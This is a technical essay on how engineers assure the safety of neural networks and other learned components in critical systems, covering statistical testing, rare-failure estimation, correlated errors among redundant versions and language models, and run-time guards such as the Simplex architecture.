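An aircraft type may fly a billion hours in its lifetime, but its makers can build confidence in its reliability in stages. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 10⁴ hours of testing support confidence in the next 10⁵, enough for a small fleet's first year. If that year passes without a failure, the total of 1.1 × 10⁵ hours supports confidence in another 1.1 × 10⁶. Five such stages take the total past a billion hours. Specialists call this bootstrapping, and Rushby and colleagues argue that it explains how certification works in industries such as commercial aviation.

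The risk does not accumulate from stage to stage. If the initial 95 percent confidence was justified, the chance that the fleet ever suffers this failure is at most 5 percent. That is still considerable for an aircraft with many critical systems, since an average of one in 20 systems with the same confidence would contain a dangerous fault.

Bishop and colleagues calculated how fleet growth shortens the future period that past evidence covers. Suppose past operation supports five times as much future operation. With a fixed number of vehicles, two months without an accident justify another ten. If new vehicles join at a steady rate, each future month contains more driving than the last, so a year without an accident justifies only about 17 more months. In one example, a pilot fleet of five vehicles runs for two years and then grows by ten a month. The period that the evidence covers drops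 to 10 months when production starts. Adding three vehicles a month for the first year keeps it from falling below about 15 months. A company could use such calculations to decide how fast to expand its fleet.

Philip Koopman, who works on autonomous vehicle safety, argued in the talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) that using this approach on public roads exposes other road users to undue risk, whether the developers rely on accumulated driving alone or also argue that the software is "probably perfect". Releasing software updates in phases has the same problem. The accompanying slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), conclude that "safety testing" without a driver is unsafe and that bootstrapping will not fix it. Koopman would instead expand operation as the safety case grows stronger.

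Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Koopman's criticism applies only to bootstrapping from tests and experience alone, and say that he accepts the method when it starts from justified confidence in the design. The talk's criticism of "probably perfect" arguments suggests that he agrees less than they say. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the earliest users bear more risk than later ones, but consider this ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the first day. This is a reasonable answer for software with strong design evidence, but a company without such evidence would be testing its starting assumption on the public.

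### Prior confidence in a learned component

For a network known to make mistakes, P is 0 and the formula gives no useful prediction, because in the worst case the network could fail at any time. Bishop and colleagues do not expect substantial confidence in a zero failure probability for self-driving cars sold to the public.

Assessors can make the weaker claim that the failure probability is no higher than some small value ε. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) base their safety argument for neural networks on this claim in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*. They take initial confidence from how developers built, trained and verified the network, then update it with operating data. Unlike a fault-free system, a network with even a small failure probability becomes less likely to survive as demands accumulate. If it misses one surge in 10,000, it has a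 99 percent chance of getting through 100 surges, 90 percent for 1,000 and 37 percent for 10,000.

The approach can still support a short trial. Bishop and colleagues imagine a developer who is 80 percent confident that a car has at most one accident in 10⁸ kilometres, and who wants 90 percent confidence of having none during the trial. The developer could then plan three times as much driving as has already been done, for example by running three cars for a month after running one car for a month. This approximation holds for about the first 100 vehicle-months, or a million kilometres, over which a car at the assumed rate would have a 1 percent chance of an accident.

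The 80 percent is harder to justify. Zhao and colleagues divide a network's error into three parts. The first is the gap between the trained network and the best network with the same architecture, and the second is the gap between that best network and the best possible classifier. They hope that good development can reduce both gaps to zero, just as careful programming may remove every fault from a program. The third part, the Bayes error, cannot be reduced. It arises when the right answer is uncertain, for example when two people label the same image differently.

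This comparison with conventional software is optimistic. Aviation has decades of failure records for products built under known rules, yet specialists still disagree about how much confidence those rules justify. Nobody has a comparable record of networks whose reducible errors turned out to be zero. Developers could base their confidence on testing, but they would need 30,000 tests without a miss to be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is at most one in 10,000. They could not then count those tests again as new evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls the application of the method to simple classifiers preliminary.

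Even strong confidence in a system's safety before testing may do little to reduce the testing required. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than average American drivers, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. Bishop and colleagues report that being 90 percent confident beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer than this target would reduce the distance to 69 million miles, about a quarter as far.

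### Generalisation bounds

Machine-learning theory offers another possible source of confidence. A generalisation bound limits how often a network will be wrong on new inputs, given its results on a sample. For a test set of n inputs that the developers did not use in training, a standard bound, which follows from Hoeffding's inequality, is

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

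where α is the chance that the bound is wrong. With 10,000 test inputs and 95 percent confidence, the added margin is 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 10⁻⁴ would take 150 million inputs, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of n. If the network makes no errors at all, the 3/n rule is far better, giving a limit of 3 × 10⁻⁴ with the same 10,000 inputs.

Other bounds use the training data and need no separate test set. They add a term for how much the network could have adapted to its examples, which makes them looser. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy obtained one of the first informative bounds of this kind for deep networks, on a task of sorting handwritten digits into two groups. It guaranteed error rates of roughly 16 to 22 percent for networks that were wrong on about 3 percent of test images. Such results help explain why networks learn, but the error rates they guarantee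 are far above the one failure in 100 demands that SIL 2 allows.

A bound also has to apply to the inputs the system will meet in use. Zhao and colleagues therefore weight errors by the operational profile, as Pai does. This weighting converts the error rate into the probability of failure on demand that IEC 61508 uses. The compressor's engineers could test dry-gas and wet-gas surges separately to see where the misses occur, but they would still need to know how common each kind is to calculate the overall probability of failure.

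### RoMA and gRoMA

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a test that regulators could use to certify networks without seeing their weights. A public authority would first set a maximum failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must withstand, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer would then estimate the failure probability with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, and the system would pass if the upper limit on the estimate did not exceed the maximum. Levy and Perl argue that this would fill a gap in laws such as the EU's AI Act, which require safety without specifying how to measure it.

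RoMA starts with one input that the network classifies correctly. It makes many randomly altered copies, runs the network on each and records the highest score given to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often a wrong score would cross a chosen threshold, even if none did in the sample. Otherwise, it transforms the scores and checks again whether they follow a normal distribution. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs of one category, such as images of pedestrians, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error.

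Researchers have compared RoMA with exact counts for the ACAS Xu networks, which are small enough for a program to divide up the whole input range and calculate the true share of failures. RoMA's estimates were within 1 percent of the exact values and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In another comparison, on text with single-character typing errors, RoMA estimated that 94.44 percent of answers were correct, and the true figure was 94.61 percent. This is good accuracy for failures that happen several times in 100 cases, but it doesn't show that RoMA can tell a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ from one of 10⁻⁹.

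To make that distinction, RoMA would have to extrapolate to about six standard deviations above the mean, and would then depend on the normal distribution as heavily as Braband and Schäbe's formula does at SIL 4. Suppose that one disturbance in 10,000 falls in a small region where the network fails badly. A sample of 1,000 would miss the region about nine times out of ten, and its scores could still fit a normal distribution. Levy and Perl acknowledge that overlooking such a narrow region could lead to an unsafe system being certified.

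The scores often fail the normality check when language models receive text with typing errors. Levy and Perl suggest switching to a related disturbance whose scores pass, such as replacing words with similar ones. The certificate would then cover word substitutions but not the typing errors that users would still make.

They illustrate the proposal with an automatic braking system and a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, but report no measured results. They note that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the required sample size in advance. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at their confidence level of 99 percent, developers would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take over 70,000 years at a million a second. gRoMA starts only from images that the network already classifies correctly. It therefore leaves out any pedestrian whom the network misses in an undisturbed image, so the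 result measures robustness to disturbances and not the system's overall failure rate.

### Searching for rare failures

Instead of waiting for dangerous cases to turn up, testers can simulate them more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. The technique is called importance sampling. Each failure counts with a weight equal to its true probability divided by its probability in the simulation:

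estimated failure probability = (1/N) × Σ p(x)/s(x), over every failed test x

where N is the number of tests, p(x) is the input's probability in real operation and s(x) its probability in the simulation. If testers make half of the compressor's simulated surges wet instead of 5 percent, each wet miss has a weight of 0.1 and each dry miss a weight of 1.9. They need about a quarter as many tests to reach the same precision.

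The saving grows when failures are rarer and the testers know where to look. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations for a self-driving car, and reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. A saving of that size could make it practical to test for a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. But the simulation must accurately represent the car, its sensors and other drivers, and the testers must search every important region where failures occur. If they overlook one, the estimated failure rate will probably be too low, and they won't be able to tell from the results.

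Wu and Hilton tested similar methods on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They chose output words with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and established the true probabilities with about four billion random samples. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these words even once. One method, importance sampling, searched for inputs that made the chosen word more likely. Another fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated from it, much as RoMA does with scores. Both were more accurate than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the most accurate. The models had at most four layers, and Wu and Hilton specified the input distribution exactly, which nobody can do for real users' requests.

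In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested larger models by measuring how likely each of many requests was to produce a harmful answer. They used the riskiest requests in the sample to forecast the highest risk among up to 1,000 times as many requests. Most of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the measured risk. That is useful for deciding where to look for problems, but each SIL band spans only a factor of ten, so an error of that size could put a system in the wrong band.

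### When the operational profile is wrong

More computing power, faster simulation and better statistics can all reduce the problem of sample size, but engineers cannot use them to determine what conditions the system will encounter in use.

If engineers know which kinds of demand they tested, they can allow for a change in the mix. Suppose the compressor's network passes 3,000 simulated surges without a miss, 2,850 with dry gas and 150 with wet gas. The 95 percent limit is then one miss in 1,000. If wet gas later accounts for 20 percent of surges instead of 5, the limit becomes four times as high, or one miss in 250, because the worst possibility consistent with the test is that all the misses occur with wet gas. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo) gives a way to calculate limits when the test profile and the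 operational profile differ.

Conservative Bayesian methods can also carry evidence from one setting to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example for autonomous vehicles with a target failure probability of 10⁻³. The assessors have 80 percent prior confidence in the vehicle and 90 percent confidence in a further assumption that links its safety in the new setting to its safety in the old one. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, the worst-case confidence is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to only 89.9 percent. More of them would hardly help, because the limit depends mainly on the assumptions.

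This kind of calculation covers only the types of demand included in the test. If a new supplier's gas contains oil droplets and no test surge did, the results give no upper limit on how often the network will miss such surges, even after a million more tests with dry and wet gas.

Conventional software's advantage here goes beyond the number of tests. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that confidence in the absence of faults does not depend on how often each demand occurs, so it remains valid in any new use with the same range of demands and the same required responses. By contrast, a network's measured error rate has to be established again whenever those frequencies change.

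## Experiments on whether redundant versions fail independently

Testing can realistically show that a system fails on no more than about one demand in 1,000, which is too often for many safety functions. Engineers have long hoped to do better by combining several moderately reliable versions. If either of two versions can stop the compressor's motor, the shutdown fails only when both miss the same demand:

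P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

Two versions, A and B, fail independently if A's failure does not change the probability that B fails. Engineers can multiply the two versions' failure probabilities to get the probability that both fail only if the versions fail independently.

Two copies of the same program fail on the same inputs, so the probability that the second fails on an input that defeats the first is 1. The second copy protects against a broken computer but not against a fault in the program. For separately written programs, this probability should fall somewhere between 1 and the value expected if they failed independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA study, warns that the success of redundant hardware does not show where it falls, because hardware fails from wear and software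 fails from design faults.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same requirements, and a voter takes the majority output. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310, and Swedish railways used a similar arrangement for signals around Gothenburg. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

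Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to check radar points against 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

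The programs did well individually. Six never failed, the worst failed 9,656 times, and the average was about 700 failures. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight programs failed together on two of those.

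About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. One program failed 231 times because of this and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. The shared faults Knight and Leveson had examined all occurred in programs from both universities, so common teaching at one of them does not explain the result.

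Voting still helped. The average group of three failed on about 40 inputs per million, roughly 18 times fewer than the average single program. From the individual failure counts, I calculate that the group figure would have been about one per million if the programs had failed independently.

### The criticism and the reply

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and his former students at UCLA. They called the student programmers' development process casual, the testing inadequate and the program too small. In their own experiment, which had stricter rules, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

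In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that counting identical faults does not test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ. The NASA study later tested 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence. The average failure rate fell from 6 in 1,000 inputs for one program to 2 in 10,000 for three used together.

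This counters the claim that better rules would have produced independence. It applies less clearly to professional teams, because students wrote the programs in all of these experiments.

The critics also objected that two failed programs should count as a system failure only if they give the same wrong output, since otherwise they cannot outvote the third. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority still fails to deliver its service. The objection has some merit where disagreement can trigger a safe response, as on the A310, where the flap system disconnects. It doesn't apply to the compressor, because its shutdown has only two possible outputs, "stop" and "run", so two versions that both miss a dangerous pressure always give the same wrong output.

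### Why hard inputs cause joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programmers who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. They imagined the whole population of programs that developers might write for a given specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that would fail on it, so it measures how hard the input is. If developers pick two programs at random from this population, then

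P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)

The first term on the right is what the joint failure probability would be if the versions failed independently. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so the true joint probability is normally higher than this term.

Suppose the compressor has two separately trained networks, either of which can trigger the shutdown. As before, 5 percent of pressure surges involve wet gas, which is harder to recognise:

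| Surges | Share | One network misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry gas (easy) | 95% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Wet gas (hard) | 5% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2,500 |
| All | 100% | about 1 in 900 | about 1 in 50,000 |

Squaring the overall miss rate would put the chance that both networks miss a surge at about one in 830,000, which is 17 times too low. When one network misses a surge, the gas is probably wet, so the other network is much more likely to miss it too.

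Even the figure of one in 50,000 assumes that all wet surges are equally hard. If every network misses the same one in 50 wet surges and handles the rest, both networks fail together on about one demand in 1,000, and the second adds almost nothing. Engineers therefore can't calculate the joint probability of failure from average error rates, even if they measure those rates separately for wet and dry gas.

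Eckhardt and Lee also worked through an example in which a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If programs failed independently, five would bring the failure probability below 10⁻⁹, but 17 were needed under their assumptions about hard inputs. Voting makes the result worse on any input where more than half the population of programs fail, so adding programs can eventually raise the overall failure probability.

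The model assumes that every version comes from the same population. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended it in 1989 to versions developed by different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, joint failures can be rarer than they would be if the versions failed independently. This is the best theoretical argument for combining different sensors, such as a camera, which works poorly in the dark, and a radar, which darkness does not affect.

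### Programs written by AI

AI has made it easy to produce many versions. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with five AI coding systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 screening tests, and 27 of those programs never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of them made the same mistake of calculating the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

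Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider good evidence that the method is useful. The benefit varied sharply between groups, however. About 68 percent of the possible groups of three never failed, while the others failed about 416 times each on average, more than the average single program. A developer who picks one group gets either a large gain or none, and needs extensive testing to find out which. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, were careful to say that earlier experiments had shown diverse software to be more reliable only "on average".

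*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks, with 12 models and 224 programming-contest problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved 24 percent of the possible gain. No combination beat the best single model, and changing the prompt made little difference. The programs' failures overlapped even more on boundary cases, such as the largest permitted input, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

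### Shared errors among language models

Multiple-choice questions allow a more direct test, because researchers can check whether models that are wrong choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they would have chosen the same wrong answer 12.7 percent of the time by chance, and every pair did so more often. On a second leaderboard, two closely related Llama models agreed 97 percent of the time when both were wrong.

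More accurate models agreed more on their errors. Nogueira and colleagues, by contrast, found that stronger models had more distinct failures. Both results can be true, because the first concerns which wrong answer the models choose and the second which tests their programs fail.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. Even if every model had missed 80 percent of the questions, independent errors would have produced only about three such questions. By chance, the most popular wrong answer to a question would have attracted about 23 percent of the models, but its actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23 and 100 percent. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, which would cause models that gave the same correct answer to be marked wrong.

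*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had guessed among the three wrong options. Shared errors like these limit the benefit of voting. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but the vote did not always select it.

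Developers often try to avoid shared errors by using models from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models from five families, which judged whether statements were true. The probability that two models accept the same false statement is

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In one set of measurements, which read the judgments from the models' internal values, pairing models from different families reduced ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another way of reading the internal values it rose slightly. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest came from the models' individual error rates.

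Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give two models a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. If both accept only the false statement, the check misses the error because their answers are consistent.

### Networks that interpret cameras and other sensors

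Bloomfield and Rushby accept that groups of perception networks are generally more reliable than their individual members. But it is difficult to show how much more reliable a particular group is, because some scenes are hard for every network. Their example is a pedestrian thrown under the wheels of a car, a scene that hardly any training set would include.

In Gleirscher and colleagues' train detector, for example, both channels of a module would miss the same obstacle in 0.16 percent of cases if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.26, as in the language-model pairs above, this would rise to 1.2 percent, about seven times as many. This is only an illustration, because obstacle detectors may share more or fewer errors than language models.

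Using different kinds of sensors reduces some shared weaknesses, but software still has to combine their results. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle in Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and it first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software then switched between sensors and between classifications, including vehicle, bicycle and unknown, and never correctly predicted her path. The software that combined the sensor results was a single point of failure. Bloomfield and Rushby call Uber's method of combining them particularly poor, and say that developers now use better methods but that nobody knows how to provide assurance for them.

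### Whether the gain is worth an integrity level

Treating the measured error rates as probabilities of failure on demand, and ignoring the standard's other requirements, gives this comparison:

| Study | Single version fails | Vote fails | SIL band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, three programs | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 to 4 |
| NASA study, three programs | 6 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 to 3 |
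| Ron and colleagues, three programs | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | stays at 3 |
| Nogueira and colleagues, five programs | 0.12 | 0.09 | none to 1 |
| Colombian law, 15 models | 0.095 (best model) | 0.157 | 1 to none |

Redundancy improved reliability by a factor of ten, the width of one SIL band, only for the human-written programs. The result from Nogueira and colleagues moved into SIL 1 only because it was already close to the boundary, and their figures count programs that failed any test, not individual demands that failed. Even the 1986 gain is relative to an average program, and eight of the 27 programs were more reliable alone than the average group of three.

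Gorbett and colleagues' formula implies that if two networks have the same small error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is close to ρp. The correlation therefore plays much the same role as the beta factor for hardware. With a correlation of 0.26, adding a second network can reduce the probability of failure at most fourfold, however accurate both are. A tenfold reduction requires a correlation below 0.1.

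As with separately written conventional programs, demonstrating such a low correlation takes as much testing as demonstrating the result directly. Suppose each network misses one demand in 1,000, and the engineers want to claim that both miss the same demand at most once in 10,000. They must show that the second network misses no more than a tenth of the demands that the first misses. By the 3/n rule, that takes 30 misses by the first network, none shared by the second, and collecting them takes about 30,000 demands. Testing the pair as a single system for 30,000 demands without a joint miss would support the same claim.

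## Guards around an AI component

Two networks that do the same job tend to fail on the same hard cases, so the second adds less protection than engineers would like. Pairing the network with a simple conventional program, called a guard, avoids much of this problem. The guard checks the network's output while the system runs and overrides unsafe commands. Engineers then base the guarantee on the guard, which they can specify, review and perhaps prove correct, and rely little or not at all on the network being right.

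### The Simplex architecture

Simplex, the best-known arrangement of this kind, has a complex controller that does the job well, a simple controller that keeps the system safe, and a switch that selects between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers don't have to do equivalent work. The simple one can be inefficient, or useless for the system's real purpose, as long as it can keep the system safe or return it to safety.

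Suppose a neural network sets the compressor's speed to save energy, and the simple controller can only cut the motor's power. The vessel is safe up to 10 bar. At full power the pressure rises by at most 0.5 bar per second. After a power cut the motor takes four seconds to run down, and the rise slows steadily to zero. In that time the pressure can still climb by

½ × 0.5 bar per second × 4 seconds = 1 bar

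Cutting the power at any pressure up to 9 bar therefore keeps the vessel safe. These pressures make up the recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. The switch checks the pressure only every half-second, and the pressure can rise by 0.25 bar between checks, so a switch set to 9 bar could act too late. It has to cut the power at 8.75 bar, or at 8.65 bar if the sensor may read 0.1 bar too low.

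This calculation does not use the network's weights, so engineers can retrain or replace the network and the argument still holds, as long as the figures for the motor, vessel and sensor are right. The drawback is that the plant cannot use pressures between 8.75 and 10 bar.

Such arrangements are generally called run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, justifies the approach on the grounds that nobody can trace a learned component's code to requirements. The component may therefore have unexpected behavior, which the architecture must keep from affecting safety. This can show innocuity for the whole system when nobody can show it for the network. F3269, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, endorses the approach.

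### Flight tests

Unlike a compressor, an aircraft cannot stop mid-operation, so its simple controller needs a safe manoeuvre. Some fighter jets already have a system that predicts collisions with the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a less abrupt guard, tested on a modified F-16.

Their guard uses a model of the aircraft to simulate what would happen if the backup manoeuvre started now. It then calculates

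recovery margin = the smaller of (a) the smallest margin to any limit during the next T seconds and (b) the margin inside a known safe set after T seconds

The known safe set is a small group of conditions, such as steady level flight, in which the backup controller can keep the aircraft indefinitely. If the recovery margin is zero or more, the aircraft can still recover. While the margin is large, the guard passes the pilot's commands through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the guard mixes in more of the backup manoeuvre, and when the margin reaches zero, it uses only that manoeuvre.

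In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the guard enforced limits on g-forces, altitude and position. A human pilot flew the aircraft and sometimes deliberately tried to break the limits, but all of them held. A pilot doing this is a reasonable substitute for a faulty network because the mathematics doesn't depend on who issues the commands. By the 3/n rule, 14 successes support only the claim that the failure probability is below about one in five, even if the scenarios had been a random sample. Any claim near 10⁻⁹ would have to rest on the proof, and therefore on the accuracy of the aircraft model and the software that runs it.

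Other teams have flight-tested guards on automated controllers. Ancel (2024) describes NASA tests on small drones in which the safety function ran independently of an unassured autopilot. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection Using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024) describes tests of neural-network controllers under run-time assurance, using drones in place of spacecraft.

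The FAA has not treated such demonstrations as enough for certification. In June 2026 it published *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the final report of a 2021–2024 project. The project assessed run-time assurance together with contingency management, which covers what an aircraft should do after something goes wrong. The report calls for new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and for more research on real-time monitoring. It concludes that assurance methods need significant advances before they can support AI in safety-critical airborne systems.

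### A second channel that may be perfect

Engineers also need to know how low a failure rate a guard can justify. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) develops an answer from a problem at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The station's main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many to claim it was free of faults, so the requirement was only that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. A much simpler hard-wired system could also shut down the reactor. Assessors could plausibly believe that this second system had no design faults, though they could not be certain.

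Call the complex channel A and the simple one B, and suppose that either can make the plant safe. If B is perfect, it never fails, and so neither does the system. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails every time A does. The system can then fail only when A fails and B is imperfect:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

The probabilities can be multiplied here, although that was wrong for two networks that both perform poorly on wet gas. Wet gas does not affect whether somebody made a mistake when designing the simple pressure switch. Whether B is perfect does not change from one demand to the next, however hard the demand is.

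If the network misses one demand in 1,000 and assessors put the chance of a design fault in the pressure switch at one in 1,000, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one failure in a million demands. Engineers can measure the network's miss rate with a few thousand tests, and the argument holds even though channel A is a network.

The bound does not cover causes that could make both channels fail, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate probability for these. They suggest 10⁻⁵, the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause faults. The probability of hardware failure also has to be added.

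| A fails | B is imperfect | Common causes | Bound on system failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | left out | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 (no credit) | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻³ |

Once common causes of failure are included, making both channels ten times more reliable hardly changes the result. The last row gives the network no credit for reliability, so the guarantee depends on the guard alone. Engineers could strengthen that guarantee somewhat by also testing the guard, using Rushby's formula for software that may be perfect.

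The two probabilities also mean different things. The network misses one demand in 1,000 at every plant. The one-in-1,000 chance of a design fault is a degree of belief about a single design, and if the fault exists, every copy has it. So a plant most likely never fails from these causes, but there is a small chance that it fails as often as one demand in 1,000. The bound of one in a million combines these two possibilities and is not a plant's actual failure rate.

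The result holds only if B is simple enough that assessors can believe it might be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby consider imperfection probabilities between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for strongly verified software, but they acknowledge that assessors have no experience of estimating such figures. A single failure of B in final testing invalidates the claim, and the developers must then replace the whole channel. Assessors must also allow for uncertainty in both figures, for which Littlewood and Povyakalo's rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Assessors who are 95 percent confident in the figure for A and 90 percent confident in the figure for B can be 85 percent confident in the product. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure probability may be tiny instead of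 zero.

For systems that operate continuously, the bound becomes A's failure rate times the probability that its monitor is imperfect, plus the rate of failures from shared mechanisms. Aviation guidance already allows a Level A system to combine a Level C main channel with a Level A monitor. If the main channel really failed no more than 10⁻⁵ times an hour and the monitor had a 10⁻⁴ chance of imperfection, the product would be at most the familiar 10⁻⁹ per hour.

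### False alarms and the choice of what to monitor

A guard can also act when it should not. For the compressor, this means an unnecessary shutdown and lost production. In an aircraft or a car, a false alarm can be dangerous, and the main channel cannot prevent it because the guard can override that channel.

Littlewood and Rushby calculate two risks, each a failure rate multiplied by the severity of its consequences. A monitor with even a 10⁻³ chance of being imperfect greatly reduces the risk from missed failures. For false alarms, they want either modest consequences or a much stronger claim, such as a 10⁻⁶ chance of imperfection. Testing the monitor can relax that requirement, because an imperfect monitor may still raise false alarms only rarely.

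A monitor that meets its specification can still do harm if it checks the wrong property. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had received roll rates above 40 degrees per second, which were real but which its designers had considered physically implausible. It treated them as a sign of a faulty data connection and triggered a reset.

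The opposite mistake contributed to a fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 in 2005. Two of its four engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but the warning computer discarded its signal unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms. In their view, a better monitor would have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, revealing the problem much earlier and with less risk of a false alarm.

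### When the guard has to see

The pressure switch and the F-16's guard get their data from conventional instruments, but a guard for a self-driving car needs the positions of pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the information a car needs into two models. The local model lists the objects around the car and their positions. The domain model describes how things move, including braking distances and tyre friction. Engineers can write and check the domain model, but the local model usually comes from learned perception, and nobody can write a pixel-level specification for recognising a pedestrian.

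| Guard | Source of its local model | Can engineers assure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a drone inside a permitted area | Conventional navigation | Yes |
| Brakes for an obstacle straight ahead | Simple radar | Yes, in narrow conditions |
| Checks the car's planned path | The car's own learned perception | No |
| Checks the path with separate perception | A second learned system | Weakly |

Several published safety functions for self-driving cars check planned paths against safe-distance rules or traffic law, using the car's own model of its surroundings. If perception misses a pedestrian, a path straight through that person will pass the check.

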